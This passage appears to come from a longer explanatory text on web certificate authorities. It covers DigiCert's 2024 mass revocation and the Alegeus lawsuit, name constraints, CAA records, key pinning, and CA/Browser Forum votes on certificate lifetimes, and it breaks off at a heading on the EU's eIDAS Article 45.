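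On the evening of 29 July (UTC), DigiCert told customers that they had a day to replace their certificates. CISA's *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned that websites and services might go down. DigiCert could have revoked all the affected certificates in about an hour and a half, but hospitals, telecoms companies and cloud providers said they could not replace theirs in time. On 30 July it extended the deadline to 3 August, which it met.

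In a separate report on the delay, Rowley (2024, *DigiCert*) and colleagues who took over from him explained why a day was too short. Some customers took the warning email for a phishing attempt, and others never saw it. Most replaced certificates by hand. Even automated systems often check for renewals on a schedule and don't detect a sudden revocation. DigiCert first meant to give extra time only in exceptional cases, but so many customers claimed to be exceptional that staff could not sort the claims. It then extended the deadline to 3 August for everyone who had not already finished.

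DigiCert's only promised remedy was to support ACME Renewal Information, which lets a certificate authority tell customers' software to renew early. Critics replied that this would not help customers without such software. DigiCert first gave the due date as January 2038, then corrected it to December 2024 after someone pointed out the error.

Google declined to tell DigiCert whether to delay, but said that a delay alone was no reason to act against DigiCert. Google had announced Entrust's removal only a month earlier. The difference in treatment is defensible, because DigiCert finished in five days, while Entrust took 94 days to replace about a third as many certificates. Five days was still five times the limit, and DigiCert counted the time only from when it had the list of certificates, nearly two days after its engineers had confirmed the fault.

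The revocations may also have achieved less than the effort suggests. *The DigiCert DCV Bug* (2024), by the internet-scanning company Censys, found 33,201 of the affected certificates on public sites on 30 July and 26,373 a week later. DigiCert had revoked nearly all of them by then, so thousands of sites were still using revoked certificates. The rules prescribe the reason "superseded" for this kind of revocation, and the list of revoked certificates that Google pushes to Chrome omits those revoked for that reason. If it also did so in 2024, many Chrome users would have seen no warning, and an impostor's certificate would have kept working for them too.

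### A customer goes to court

Alegeus Technologies, an American company that runs payment systems for health benefits, sued DigiCert on 30 July rather than wait for an extension. It filed the suit in a federal court in Utah for breach of contract, as heise online's *DigiCert* reported. The same day, it won a temporary restraining order that barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates for up to seven days. The filing covered 72 certificates.

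*Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), a blog post that quotes the filing, reports that Alegeus sued mainly because it had to coordinate the change with hundreds of clients, and its contracts generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice. The post questions why a company that knew about the 24-hour rule had signed such contracts. Alegeus also had a master agreement with DigiCert that stated it was the whole contract and apparently did not mention revocation. DigiCert later confirmed that a separate subscriber agreement allowed it to revoke, but the court had not seen all the documents when it ruled.

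According to the slides in the CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), Alegeus argued that millions of people might lose access to their health accounts, while a week's delay would not harm DigiCert. No one before the court represented the site's visitors, whom revocation protects. They were probably safe in this case because, as a reader of the blog post observed, a company that swears to a court that the certificates are its own removes most of the doubt about who requested them. But the precedent is dangerous because a customer might seek the same order when a thief has its key.

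The order did not cause the general delay, because it covered only one customer and, by DigiCert's timeline, the company had decided the circumstances were exceptional before the court ruled. The two sides settled within days, and DigiCert revoked Alegeus's certificates at about the same time as the others.

CAs and browser makers have since discussed how to prevent a repeat. The Forum's slides suggest requiring CAs to contest such orders, helping outside groups to address the court, and publishing the names of customers who seek them. A rival CA proposed banning those customers. Hollebeek, who led DigiCert's response after Rowley left, doubted that a CA could restrict anyone's right to go to court. Another suggestion was to make the deadline too short for customers to get a court order. This would also give honest customers less time to replace their certificates.

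Dickson, writing for himself and not for Google, proposed that a CA test control of a domain by several independent methods before signing a certificate. If one method later proved faulty, the certificate could remain valid on the basis of the others. DigiCert liked the idea but did not commit to it. In 2024 it would have spared most of the 6,807 customers from revocation if they had passed a second check. A certificate whose private key had leaked would still need to be revoked.

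## Restricting one authority's reach: name constraints, CAA records and key pinning

Better domain checks make a CA less likely to issue a certificate to an impostor, but nearly every CA can still issue certificates for nearly every domain. Three mechanisms limit that power. A name constraint restricts a CA to certain domains. A CAA record lets a domain's owner list the CAs that may issue certificates for it. A key pin specifies which keys a browser should expect at a particular site.

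### Name constraints

RFC 5280, the standard for certificates, has an optional Name Constraints field, which a CA can put into an intermediate certificate that it signs. *Fine-grained CDN Delegation* (2025) explains that the field lists permitted and excluded names. Each entry covers a domain and everything beneath it. Suppose a CA gives a university an intermediate that permits example.edu but excludes hospital.example.edu. The university can sign for library.example.edu, but browsers will reject any certificate it signs for records.hospital.example.edu or for a bank. The same limits apply to any further intermediate that the university signs.

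Because the browser enforces the limit, it holds even if a thief steals the university's key. It fails in software that ignores the field, so RFC 5280 requires CAs to mark the field "critical", which makes software reject the certificate if it cannot process the limit. In 2012, the CA/Browser Forum allowed CAs to leave the mark off so that older programs would still accept the certificate, though they would not enforce the limit. The limit can also fail if a CA writes the lists carelessly. For example, a list of permitted domains does not restrict numerical internet addresses, so the CA has to exclude those separately.

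Browser makers can also write such a limit into their own software, and Google did so twice after mis-issuance by government CAs.

On 3 December 2013 Google learned of unauthorised certificates for several of its domains. Google traced them to an intermediate under the root of ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency (*Further improving digital certificate security*, 2013). ANSSI found that a commercial device had used the intermediate to inspect encrypted traffic on a private network, with the users' knowledge. In a public statement quoted in *New bad Google MITM cert*, a thread on an EFF mailing list, ANSSI blamed human error during work to improve security at the finance ministry. A CA belonging to the French Treasury had signed the certificates. If the Treasury's intermediate had carried a list of permitted government domains, the device could not have impersonated Google.

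Google blocked the intermediate and alerted the other browser makers, and Mozilla shipped its own block in Firefox 26. Markham explained in a comment on Mozilla's announcement (Mozilla, 2013) that the certificate contained no address for a revocation list or an OCSP server, so browsers could not have learned of a revocation in the usual way. A reader there asked why Mozilla did not remove ANSSI's root, since the agency had reported the problem only after Google found it. Google instead said on 12 December that a future version of Chrome would accept ANSSI's certificates only under .fr and the top-level domains of twelve French overseas territories.

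The Indian case was worse because nobody knew its extent. The National Informatics Centre (NIC), a government body, held several intermediate certificates under the root of India's Controller of Certifying Authorities (CCA). Microsoft's store included that root, so Internet Explorer and Chrome on Windows accepted it, but Mozilla's store did not (The Hacker News, *Google catches Indian Government Agency with Fake Digital Certificates*, 2014). Google learned of the false certificates on 2 July 2014 (Dark Reading, *Fake Google Digital Certificates Found & Confiscated*). Investigators identified four, three for Google domains and one for Yahoo. But Google's Adam Langley said he knew of others and could only conclude that the scope was unknown (Gheorghe, *Google Blocks Rogue Digital Certificates from India*, 2014).

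Chromium's *Certificate Blocklist* records that Chrome rejected NIC's intermediates entirely and limited the CCA to part of the .in domain. Google could therefore restrict a root that Microsoft had admitted, without the CCA's cooperation. Three weeks later a reader of Google's *Maintaining digital certificate security* (2014) complained that the CCA had reversed its own action against NIC, yet Chrome still rejected NIC's certificates.

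A rule of this kind applies to particular keys, so it does not automatically cover a CA's new roots. When the CCA applied to join the Firefox store, it told Mozilla that Microsoft had also accepted its newer roots, named for 2014 and 2015. Google had to add each new root to its rule for the limit to cover it. The limit also did not protect Indian sites in the permitted part of .in from mistakes by the CCA, just as .fr sites remained exposed to mistakes by ANSSI.

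### Why few public roots have limits

Another reader of Google's announcement asked it to do the same for most CAs with an obvious territory, especially government ones. The benefit would be real. Take the earlier formula with 100 CAs that each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, which gives a 63% chance of at least one failure. If 40 of them could sign only for domains in other countries, a bank would be exposed to 60, and the figure would fall to about 45%. (The 40 is an invented number.)

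Several obstacles probably explain why root programs have not widely limited CAs to certain domain endings. Most CAs sell to customers anywhere, and one customer may use several endings. A French firm, for example, may use .com, .fr and .eu in a single certificate. Roots are also slow to replace, so a CA that wrote a limit into its root could not easily widen it later. A limit also leaves users in the permitted territory with a bad CA, which is why Mozilla refused WoSign's offer to serve only China. Google's treatment of ANSSI and the CCA is open to the same objection.

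Government CAs are the easiest to confine because they mostly certify their own offices. Microsoft already restricts them by policy. For other organisations, limits make more sense on intermediate CAs, where a company or university signs only for domains it owns.

### CAA records: the owner's list

Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) gives the choice to the domain's owner. She publishes records in DNS like these:

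```
example.com.  CAA  0 issue "ca-one.example"
example.com.  CAA  0 issuewild ";"
example.com.  CAA  0 iodef "mailto:security@example.com"
```

The "issue" line permits one CA, identified by its domain name. The "issuewild" line covers wildcard certificates such as *.example.com, and the lone semicolon means no CA may issue them. The "iodef" line gives an address for reports of refused requests, though CAs don't have to send any. The zero is a flag. If the owner changes it to mark a line as critical, a CA that doesn't recognise the line's tag must refuse to issue.

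Before a CA signs a certificate for shop.example.com, it looks for CAA records at that name, then removes one label at a time and checks example.com and then com. It obeys the first set it finds, so a record on a subdomain overrides the one above it. If it finds none, any CA may issue the certificate. CAs have had to make this check since September 2017. A CA that gets the check wrong must revoke the certificate within 24 hours.

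Browsers do not check CAA records, and could not usefully do so. The records show which CAs the domain owner permits today, and a valid certificate may come from a CA the owner used last month. CAA therefore depends on the CA's honesty and control of its own systems, and *An Empirical Survey on the Early Adoption of DNS Certification Authority Authorization* (2018) notes that it does not address threats from insecure CAs. DigiNotar's intruder would have skipped the check. But a record naming only other CAs could have stopped SSL.com from issuing a certificate for aliyun.com after it misread an email reply.

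Suppose that each CA's 1% risk consists of a 0.5% chance of an honest mistake and a 0.5% chance of compromise. With a record that names one CA, mistakes at the other 99 no longer matter, but a compromise at any of the 100 still does. By the formula, the yearly chance of a false certificate falls from about 63% to about 40%. The even split is an assumption. If mistakes are more common than compromises, as the cases so far suggest, the record helps more.

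### Binding an account, and signing the answer

A basic record has another weakness. If it permits a CA that serves the general public, an attacker can apply to that same CA and beat its domain check by hijacking a route. Ristić (2026), in *ACME CAA Extensions to Become Mandatory*, explains two additions that close this gap:

```
example.com.  CAA  0 issue "ca-one.example; accounturi=acct:4711@ca-one.example; validationmethods=dns-01"
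```

The "accounturi" part limits issuance to one customer account at the CA. For CAs that use ACME, the standard protocol for automated issuance, its value is the web address of an account whose holder signs each request with a private key. The "validationmethods" part allows only the DNS form of the domain check. Such a record would probably have stopped the thieves who robbed KLAYswap's customers, because they had neither the owner's account nor, as far as anyone knows, control of the domain's DNS.

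Some CAs, including Let's Encrypt, already obey these additions, but others may ignore them. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC098v2* (2026) requires all CAs to obey them from 15 March 2027. Among the CAs that voted, only the Greek authority HARICA opposed the change. A domain owner can benefit sooner by naming a single CA that already supports the additions, since the basic rule then excludes the rest.

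All this assumes that the CA receives the owner's real CAA record. An attacker who can tamper with the CA's DNS lookups could forge an answer or make the record appear not to exist. DNSSEC prevents this, and since 15 March 2026 the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-085v2* (2025) has required CAs to check DNSSEC signatures wherever a domain has them. The rule covers lookups for both CAA and domain control, but only from the CA's main location. The Forum's *Ballot SC100* (2026) confirmed that checking signatures at remote locations is optional.

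When a CA checks the CAA record of a signed domain, it must not treat a bad signature as permission to issue a certificate. DigiCert tells customers that a broken DNSSEC set-up will stop their certificates from being issued. According to Ristić's newsletter, on 5 May 2026 an error at DENIC, the German registry, made lookups fail for all .de domains on resolvers that checked signatures. A CA that followed the rule could not have issued certificates for those domains until the lookups worked again.

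For a domain not signed with DNSSEC, a CA whose CAA lookup fails may issue a certificate as if the owner had no objection, if the fault is outside the CA's own systems and it has retried at least once. An attacker who can block the CA's queries may therefore be able to bypass the owner's restriction without forging anything.

*Cryptographically-Secured Domain Validation* (Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes another CAA tag that lets a domain owner require the CA to use only authenticated channels for every step of domain validation. If the owner marks the tag critical, CAs that don't recognize it must refuse to issue a certificate, so an attacker cannot evade the requirement by choosing one of them. The researchers tested the design with real attacks and checked it with a formal verification tool. The design assumes that CAs are honest.

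Few domain owners use CAA. *CAA records in 2026* (2026), from a company that offers DNS checks, found records on 17.9% of .org domains, 9.4% of .com domains and 1.6% of .ru domains. The last figure represents two domains out of 125, so the survey gives only a rough idea. DNSSEC is also rare, so the full combination must be rarer still. Fotouhi Tehrani, Hiesgen and colleagues (2026), in *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)*, argue that flaws in CAA's concept and daily operation weaken it even where owners adopt it.

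Strict settings also cause trouble for domain owners. In a Let's Encrypt forum thread with the same title as Ristić's article, *ACME CAA Extensions to Become Mandatory*, one participant who had locked down a domain listed what now made its renewals fail, including a changed account, a DNSSEC fault and mismatched copies of the DNS records. The participant expected many other users to break their own records and ask for help.

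### Key pinning

A pin works against a compromised CA because the browser enforces it. Chrome's list of expected keys for Google's sites exposed the DigiNotar certificate in 2011. Seth Schoen of EFF wrote in *New bad Google MITM cert* that pinning had exposed the ANSSI certificates too.

HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP) was an attempt to give every site this protection. Evans, Palmer and Sleevi published the standard in 2015. A site sent its pins in a header, a line of instructions that accompanies a web page:

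```
Public-Key-Pins: pin-sha256="[hash of current key]"; pin-sha256="[hash of spare key]"; max-age=5184000
```

The browser stored the pins for the stated number of seconds, here 60 days. On each later visit, it refused to connect unless at least one key in the site's certificate chain matched a pin, even if an approved CA had issued the certificate. A site could pin its own key or one belonging to its CA. The standard also required a spare pin for a key outside the current chain, so that the site could recover if it lost the key in use.

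Pinning did not protect a browser's first visit to a site, because the browser had no pins yet. The greater danger was that a site could lock out its own visitors. If a company lost both pinned keys in a server failure, it could get a new certificate within minutes, but returning visitors' browsers would reject it for up to 60 days. The company could not send them a correction, because browsers accepted new pins only over a connection that matched the old ones.

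Pinning the CA's keys instead made it harder for browsers to distrust that CA. If they distrusted it, they would reject the site's old certificate because of its root and a new one from another CA because of the pin.

Attackers could also use pinning against a site. An attacker who took over a site for an hour could obtain a certificate for his own key and send visitors a header that pinned that key, with a long expiry. After the owner regained control, those visitors' browsers would still accept only the attacker's key, and he could demand a ransom for it. Sites that had never used HPKP were equally exposed, because browsers applied the header from whoever controlled the server.

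Google announced in October 2017 that it planned to drop HPKP, citing low use and the risks of lockout and hostile pins. It removed HPKP in Chrome 72 in January 2019, and Firefox switched it off about a year later. Google preferred Certificate Transparency, which has no pins for an attacker to set.

DANE, an older proposal, puts the expected certificate or key in the domain's signed DNS records. The owner can correct a mistake by editing the record, and DANE protects even first-time visitors. But the browser has to verify the DNSSEC signatures itself, and Cimaszewski and colleagues report that nearly 85% of users rely on their internet provider's DNS servers, which do not pass the signatures on. The main practical argument for putting the check at the CA, as CAA does, is that CAs can verify DNSSEC far more easily than browsers on billions of devices can.

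The pin lists built into browsers outlived HPKP. They protect first visits, and an attacker cannot add to them by taking over a site. The browser maker can correct a wrong pin in an update. But each site must arrange its entry with the browser maker, so the lists cover few sites. A commenter in lelf's thread *Further improving digital certificate security* (2013), on a technology forum, called pinning the only technique known to have caught a real CA-assisted interception, but said it doesn't scale. Chrome also ignores its pins when the chain ends in a root that someone has manually installed on the computer, so that employers can inspect traffic on their own machines. The same exception applies to a root that a government persuades citizens to install.

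### Who holds the control, and what a mistake costs

| Mechanism | Who sets it | Who enforces it | If it is too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name constraint | the CA above, or the browser maker | browser | sites outside the limit fail in every browser that applies it |
| CAA record | domain owner | CA | renewals fail, but existing certificates work until they expire |
| HPKP | whoever controls the site | browser | returning visitors cannot connect until the pins expire |
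| Built-in pin | browser maker, by agreement with the site | browser | nobody with that browser can connect until an update arrives |

Mistakes with CAA do less harm and are easier to fix than mistakes with HPKP were, which probably explains why CAA became compulsory for CAs while HPKP disappeared, even though HPKP gave stronger protection. A site owner with a faulty CAA record usually finds out at renewal, while her site still works, and can repair the record herself. Faulty HPKP pins were stored in visitors' browsers, where she could not correct them.

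An ordinary site owner is left with CAA, which works only if every CA checks the record properly. If an intruder controls a CA, she has to rely on the logs to reveal a false certificate and on browser makers to act on it. Google's own sites have had better protection since at least 2011.

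## How the rules are made: the fight over certificate lifetimes

An owner's CAA record works only because the Baseline Requirements oblige CAs to read it, and the CA/Browser Forum writes those requirements by vote. One of its longest disputes has been over how long a certificate may last. The limit determines how often website owners must renew and how long a bad certificate can remain valid if nobody revokes it. In 2019 the browser makers lost a vote to shorten the limit, and within a year two of them had imposed the shorter one anyway.

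### Who votes, and how many votes a rule needs

The Forum does most of its work in working groups, each responsible for one subject, such as website certificates, code signing or email. A group can adopt rules within its charter without asking the whole Forum. The CA/Browser Forum's *Server Certificate Working Group* page lists 54 CAs and ten makers of browsers and similar software as members of the group for website certificates. Auditors' bodies, researchers and companies such as Netflix may take part but cannot vote. Website owners, who have to renew the certificates, have no vote as such.

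The CA/Browser Forum's *Server Certificate Working Group Charter* sets voting conditions for CAs and browser makers. A CA needs a recent audit and must be issuing certificates that at least one browser member accepts. It loses its vote if all browser members stop accepting them. A browser maker must update its product at least every six months and state publicly that it requires CAs to follow the Baseline Requirements.

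Anyone proposing a ballot needs two other members to endorse it. After at least seven days of discussion, members vote for seven days on a public mailing list. A ballot passes if it wins two-thirds of the CA votes and more than half of the browser votes, with at least one yes vote from each group. Abstentions don't count, so if 31 CAs vote yes or no, 11 no votes are enough to block a proposal that every browser maker supports.

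The browser side often casts very few votes. When the code-signing group cut the lifetime of its certificates in 2025, Microsoft cast the only browser-side vote, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025). Microsoft could have stopped the change by itself.

After a vote to amend the rules, members have 30 days to declare any patents they want to exclude from the Forum's licensing terms. The new text then takes effect and binds CAs through the root programs' policies and the yearly audit. Google, for instance, rejects an audit that uses criteria that were replaced more than 30 days before the audit period began.

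### The CAs vote no, and Apple goes ahead

In 2019 a website certificate could last 825 days. The CA could also issue it based on a domain check up to 825 days old, so a mistaken check could affect users for about four and a half years. Sleevi, of Google, proposed cutting both periods to roughly 13 months, and Apple and Let's Encrypt endorsed the proposal.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) argued that CAs kept misreading the rules and that shorter certificate lifetimes would clear away the resulting faulty certificates sooner. It also pointed out that a CA can backdate a certificate to escape a new rule, as WoSign had done, and that backdating gains less when certificates expire sooner. The 47-day limit that the Forum later adopted would have defeated WoSign's backdating, because the certificate that appeared in June 2016 with a start date of 20 December 2015 would have expired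 on 5 February 2016.

Some customers worried about periods when they freeze changes to their systems, which could last through February. Sleevi moved the start from March to April 2020 to allow for them, but the ballot still failed. All seven browser makers that voted were in favour, against only 11 of the 31 CAs that took a side. (The Forum's results page wrongly says that the ballot met the CA threshold, although it records the ballot as failed.)

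At a meeting in Bratislava in February 2020, Apple told the Forum that it would apply the limit itself. Safari would reject any certificate issued from 1 September 2020 that was valid for more than 398 days. Entrust's *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020) warned that Apple might also stop accepting the root of a CA that issued such a certificate. The limit covered only certificates issued under roots preinstalled on Apple's systems, so companies could still choose the lifetimes of their internal certificates.

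CAs were unsure how binding Apple's announcement was. In May, Santoni (2020), in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, asked Apple to state publicly that it would treat longer certificates as a breach of its root policy, arguing that nobody could infer this from the announcement. Another member wrote that, without a published policy, people might wonder whether an email was an official Apple position.

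Google then announced the same limit for Chrome. Cooper (2020), a consultant, estimated that the two companies' browsers made up more than 80% of browsers in use. The Forum's refusal had therefore delayed the limit by about five months, from April to September 2020.

In 2021 a ballot cut the time CAs could reuse domain checks to 398 days, which was the other half of the proposal defeated in 2019. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC042* (2021) lists 26 CAs in favour and none against, though it also gives the number in favour as 24. Thirteen of the 26 listed had voted no in 2019.

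### The 2025 ballot

In January 2025 Clint Wilson of Apple proposed a much larger cut, to 47 days. Representatives of Google, Mozilla and the CA Sectigo endorsed it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that no CA opposed it.

| Ballot | Subject | CAs: yes / no / abstain | Browsers: yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC022v2 (2019) | lifetimes and domain checks to 398 days | 11 / 20 / 2 | 7 / 0 |
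| SC042 (2021) | domain checks to 398 days | 26 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| SC081v3 (2025) | lifetimes to 47 days, domain checks to 10 | 25 / 0 / 5 | 4 / 0 |

Six of the CAs that voted yes in 2025 had voted no in 2019, including GlobalSign and GoDaddy. Three other opponents from 2019 abstained. Entrust was one of them, abstaining days before Microsoft stopped accepting its new certificates.

The ballot doesn't record why CAs changed their minds. Apple's action in 2020 probably mattered most, since it had shown them that a no vote would not preserve longer lifetimes. The new schedule also gave CAs nearly four years to reach the final limit, while the 2019 ballot had given them about seven months. CAs had less to lose commercially, too. SSL.com, for example, sells a yearly service and replaces the certificate as often as needed, so shorter lifetimes don't reduce what a customer pays.

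No member excluded anything during the patent review, and the schedule took effect on 16 May 2025 (Zacharopoulos, *Results of Review Period*, 2025). *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the dates of the steps below. The third column assumes that owners wait until the last day to renew. The fourth applies the same assumption to the 2,798 faulty certificates that JPMorgan Chase still had to replace during the Entrust dispute.

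| Certificates issued | Maximum lifetime | Renewals a year, per certificate | Renewals a day for 2,798 certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| before September 2020 | 825 days | 0.4 | 3 |
| from 1 September 2020 | 398 days | 0.9 | 7 |
| from 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 1.8 | 14 |
| from 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3.7 | 28 |
| from 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 | 60 |

In practice, owners will renew before the last day. If they renew monthly, that will be 12 renewals a year in 2029, compared with about one under the 398-day limit.

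A wrongly issued certificate that nobody revokes can last 398 days under the old limit and 47 under the new one. The final rules also cut the time a CA can reuse a domain check from 398 days to 10. If an impostor passed a check once under the old rules, the CA could issue another certificate based on it 398 days later, and that certificate could last another 398 days, for a total of 796 days. Under the final rules, the total is 57 days.

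### What the shorter limit protects against

The proposers argued mainly that revocation is unreliable, whereas browsers reliably enforce the expiry date. They added that certificates become outdated even when the CA made no mistake. For example, the previous owner of a domain may still hold a working certificate for it. Short lifetimes also make it quicker to retire an algorithm that turns out to be weak.

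A 47-day limit on certificate lifetimes would have prevented most of the emergency over DigiCert's missing underscore, and Alegeus would have had no reason to go to court. DigiCert repaired the fault on 6 June 2024 but told customers only on 29 July. Under the shorter limit, certificates issued before the repair would have expired by 23 July, and DigiCert would have had to revoke only those it issued soon after the repair using an old check.

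Shorter certificate lifetimes would also speed up the removal of a CA. When Google set its cutoff for Entrust at 11 November 2024, the last certificates from before that date could remain valid until 14 December 2025. With a 47-day limit, they would have expired by 28 December 2024. Browser makers could then refuse new certificates and wait seven weeks for the old ones to expire, instead of having to choose between a long wait and breaking sites.

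The limit does much less against quick attacks, such as the one on KLAYswap, whose customers were robbed within hours. It does nothing about a stolen or guessable CA key like eMudhra's, because whoever has the key can keep signing new certificates until browsers block the intermediate.

### What it costs those who must renew

The burden falls mainly on owners who replace certificates by hand, as many of Entrust's and DigiCert's customers did in 2024. A company that freezes system changes for four weeks will have only 19 days to replace a 47-day certificate. Encryption Consulting, which advises companies on certificates and so gains from such changes, calls manual management "unsustainable" under the new schedule.

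The proposers replied that the Baseline Requirements have always obliged CAs to revoke certificates within 24 hours in some cases, so owners should already be able to replace them that fast. This is a fair reading of the rules, but it doesn't quite answer the complaint, because an owner who can manage one emergency in five years may still find eight routine renewals a year expensive. The better reply is that software can handle the renewals and will also leave owners better prepared for an emergency. That holds for ordinary web servers but is less convincing for old equipment that cannot run such software. Owners of that equipment may have to stop using public certificates.

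The proposers also conceded that nobody could foresee every effect of the change, so they spread it over several years and left room to alter the schedule.

The first step, to 200 days, has caused CAs little visible trouble. SSL.com moved four days early and has issued 198-day certificates since 11 March 2026, according to its updated page *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*. In July the CA/Browser Forum passed *Ballot SC102* (2026) to bring the EV guidelines into line with the new limits. All 19 CAs that voted were in favour, as were Apple and Mozilla, the only browser makers to vote. A mismatch between the same two sets of rules had started Entrust's dispute in 2023.

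It is too early to judge the effect on website owners. The first 200-day certificates expired only around the beginning of October 2026. An owner who renewed just before the change can use a 398-day certificate until mid-April 2027, when the limit will already be 100 days, and so skip the 200-day step. Many owners who renew manually may have done this on purpose.

### Rules that Google makes without a vote

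Google also sets rules for CAs in its own root policy. The Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together* says some of these rules are kept out of the Forum because not every CA that follows the Baseline Requirements wants Chrome to accept its certificates. Those rules mostly concern how a CA organises its roots.

The first rule requires CAs to keep a separate hierarchy for website certificates. Until about 2018, a CA commonly used one root for websites, email, software signing and other purposes. An intermediate certificate normally lists what its holder may sign certificates for, and one with no list may be usable for websites even if the CA never intended that. Since September 2022, Google has required new applicants' roots to be used only for websites, and on 15 June 2026 it extended the rule to roots already in its store.

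Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, missed the deadline. On 10 July Google told it that several intermediates under its root broke the rule, and the company found seven. Three listed no purposes, and the others were for uses such as timestamps and smart-card logins. None had ever issued a website certificate. Google set a cutoff of 30 September. In *Firmaprofesional*, clopez (2026) reported on the company's behalf that it had decided not to try to keep its place. By the end of August it had moved its website certificates to DigiCert's platform, and it planned to ask the browser makers to remove the root.

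The company knew about the rule in advance. Google had sent it a draft in November 2024, which it didn't answer, and it had twice confirmed that it would comply. A contributor to Mozilla's bug tracker objected that the company should have replaced and revoked the faulty intermediates, but was being allowed to leave them in place until the root was removed. The objection has some merit, since other CAs had gone to the trouble of making the change on time. DigiCert, for example, scheduled the revocation of several intermediates for May 2026.

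The dedicated-use rule also affects organisations whose servers use public certificates to identify themselves to other servers, a practice called client authentication. Google will not allow that purpose in website certificates issued from 15 March 2027. DigiCert's *CA/Browser Forum 11-20-2025* (2025) reported that all public CAs had announced they would stop offering such certificates for the web. DigiCert's customers can move to a private system or to a separate system run for the financial industry.

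A second rule limits the age of roots, which Google and Mozilla both set at 15 years. Google's transition schedule began in April 2026 and runs to 2029. Mozilla is also separating roots by purpose, and it planned to withdraw email approval from several Google and Amazon roots in April 2026, according to *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* (Wilson, 2026).

The third is the limit of two roots per CA owner from September 2027. CAs with more had to submit a plan by 15 June 2026 naming the two they would keep. DigiCert chose two of its newest and plans to start issuing from them by default on 12 November 2026, four weeks later than it first intended. Most customers need to do nothing, but those who have pinned an older DigiCert certificate or written it into their software must change their systems.

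Google consults CAs on these rules but doesn't let them vote. According to the Chrome Root Program (2025), 19 CAs sent 98 comments on the draft that contained the dedicated-hierarchy rule, and a second round brought 21 more. Google changed the text after each round. Comments had more effect on the age limit, which Google first proposed to set at seven years.

Google also enforces its own rules against CAs that have complied with the Forum's rules. In August 2026 it told the Japanese CA SECOM that a cross-signature had brought intermediates run by another company, Japan Registry Services, into Chrome's store without Google's prior approval (SECOM, 2026). Google asked for a public incident report.

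### What a vote still decides

CAs can use their votes to keep a rule out of the Forum's Baseline Requirements, but they cannot keep it out of a browser, because each browser maker may add its own requirements. Apple could act alone because few websites can accept failing on iPhones, and Google could because of Chrome's share of users. Mozilla has less leverage, which is why it chose dates close to Google's for removing Symantec. Apple and Google hold most of the power to set the rules.

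Even browsers need the Forum for some things. Chrome can read the dates in a certificate and reject one that lasts too long, but it cannot tell how a CA checked who controlled the domain. CAs must carry out the rules for those checks and auditors must test them, so it helps if the people who run the systems have debated the wording and agreed to it. Google led the group that prepared the Forum's ballot on multi-perspective validation, and no CA voted against it. The Forum also gives CAs one text and one set of dates, where four root programs might each have written their own.

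The lifetime schedule is now part of that common text. If the 100-day limit causes serious trouble in 2027, any CA that finds two endorsers can propose a delay. The proposal would need more than half of the browser votes. If Apple and Google lost the vote, they could still keep the original dates in their own software.

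## Article 45 of the EU's eIDAS regulation and state roots: who may overrule the browsers

The CA/Browser Forum cannot force a browser to accept a CA, but a law might be able to. The European Union, Kazakhstan and Russia have all tried to get round the few American organisations that decide which CAs browsers trust. In 2024 the EU adopted a regulation that obliges browsers to recognise certificates from providers its member states have approved. Kazakhstan and Russia had no such law and asked people to install a state root by hand.

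### Four lists behind nearly all software

Ma, Austgen and colleagues (2021), in *Tracing Your Roots*, collected the root lists of browsers, operating systems and software libraries. Nearly all derived from Apple, Microsoft or NSS, the free library through which Mozilla distributes its list, a structure the paper calls an inverted pyramid. Google has since become the fourth source by giving Chrome its own list. In 2025 StatCounter, which measures traffic on a large sample of websites, put Chrome at around 70% of page views worldwide, Safari at about 15%, Edge at about 5% and Firefox at 2–3%.

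Mozilla has more influence than Firefox's market share suggests, because so much other software copies its list of trusted roots. But Ma and colleagues found that those who copy it often update late and make questionable changes of their own. They also found that a copied list treats each root as either trusted or not, and mixes roots meant for different purposes. The lack of partial trust was a problem again in 2026, when Mozilla had to delete eMudhra's root to protect software that could not block individual intermediate certificates.

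Former Mozilla engineer Eric Rescorla points out on his blog, Educated Guesswork, that a website needs a certificate that works in every major browser, so a CA has to satisfy all four programs. In effect, each program can veto who sells website certificates, but an attacker needs only one program to be lax.

Fina, a state-owned financial agency in Croatia, had a root in Microsoft's store but not in the other three. On 3 September 2025 a post on Mozilla's mailing list drew attention to certificates that Fina had signed for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare later counted twelve, the earliest from February 2024. Many devices send encrypted DNS queries to that address, so someone who held such a certificate and diverted the traffic could read the queries and forge the answers. Fina said that it had entered the wrong address while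 testing its system and had destroyed the keys.

Firefox, Safari and Chrome would have rejected the Fina certificates, while Windows and Edge accepted them. Before version 108, Chrome on Windows would have accepted them too, because it still used Microsoft's list. Microsoft's root store, but not Mozilla's, had also included the Indian government root behind the false Google certificates of 2014. In both cases, Microsoft's users were exposed to a CA that Mozilla had not admitted, though two cases do not prove that Microsoft is generally less strict. The Fina certificates were in the public logs for up to 18 months before anyone reported them, and Cloudflare admitted that its monitoring had missed them.

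Google attracts the most suspicion of the four because it runs the leading browser, a free CA and several CT logs. When Chrome drops a CA, that CA's customers have to find another, and some may choose Google's. Until 2022 Chrome also required at least one SCT from a Google log, so every CA needed Google's servers to issue a certificate that worked in Chrome.

The reply to concerns about Google running both a CA and a browser is that its CA follows the same rules as its rivals and reports its mistakes in the same public tracker, and that three other programs could remove it. Google has also stopped requiring CAs to use its own certificate logs. This is a good answer on removals, since Mozilla also decided to drop Entrust. It is weaker on rule-making, because compulsory automation is a small burden for a CA like Google's, which automated early, and a much larger one for a CA whose customers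 still install certificates by hand.

### What the EU wanted, and what its critics feared

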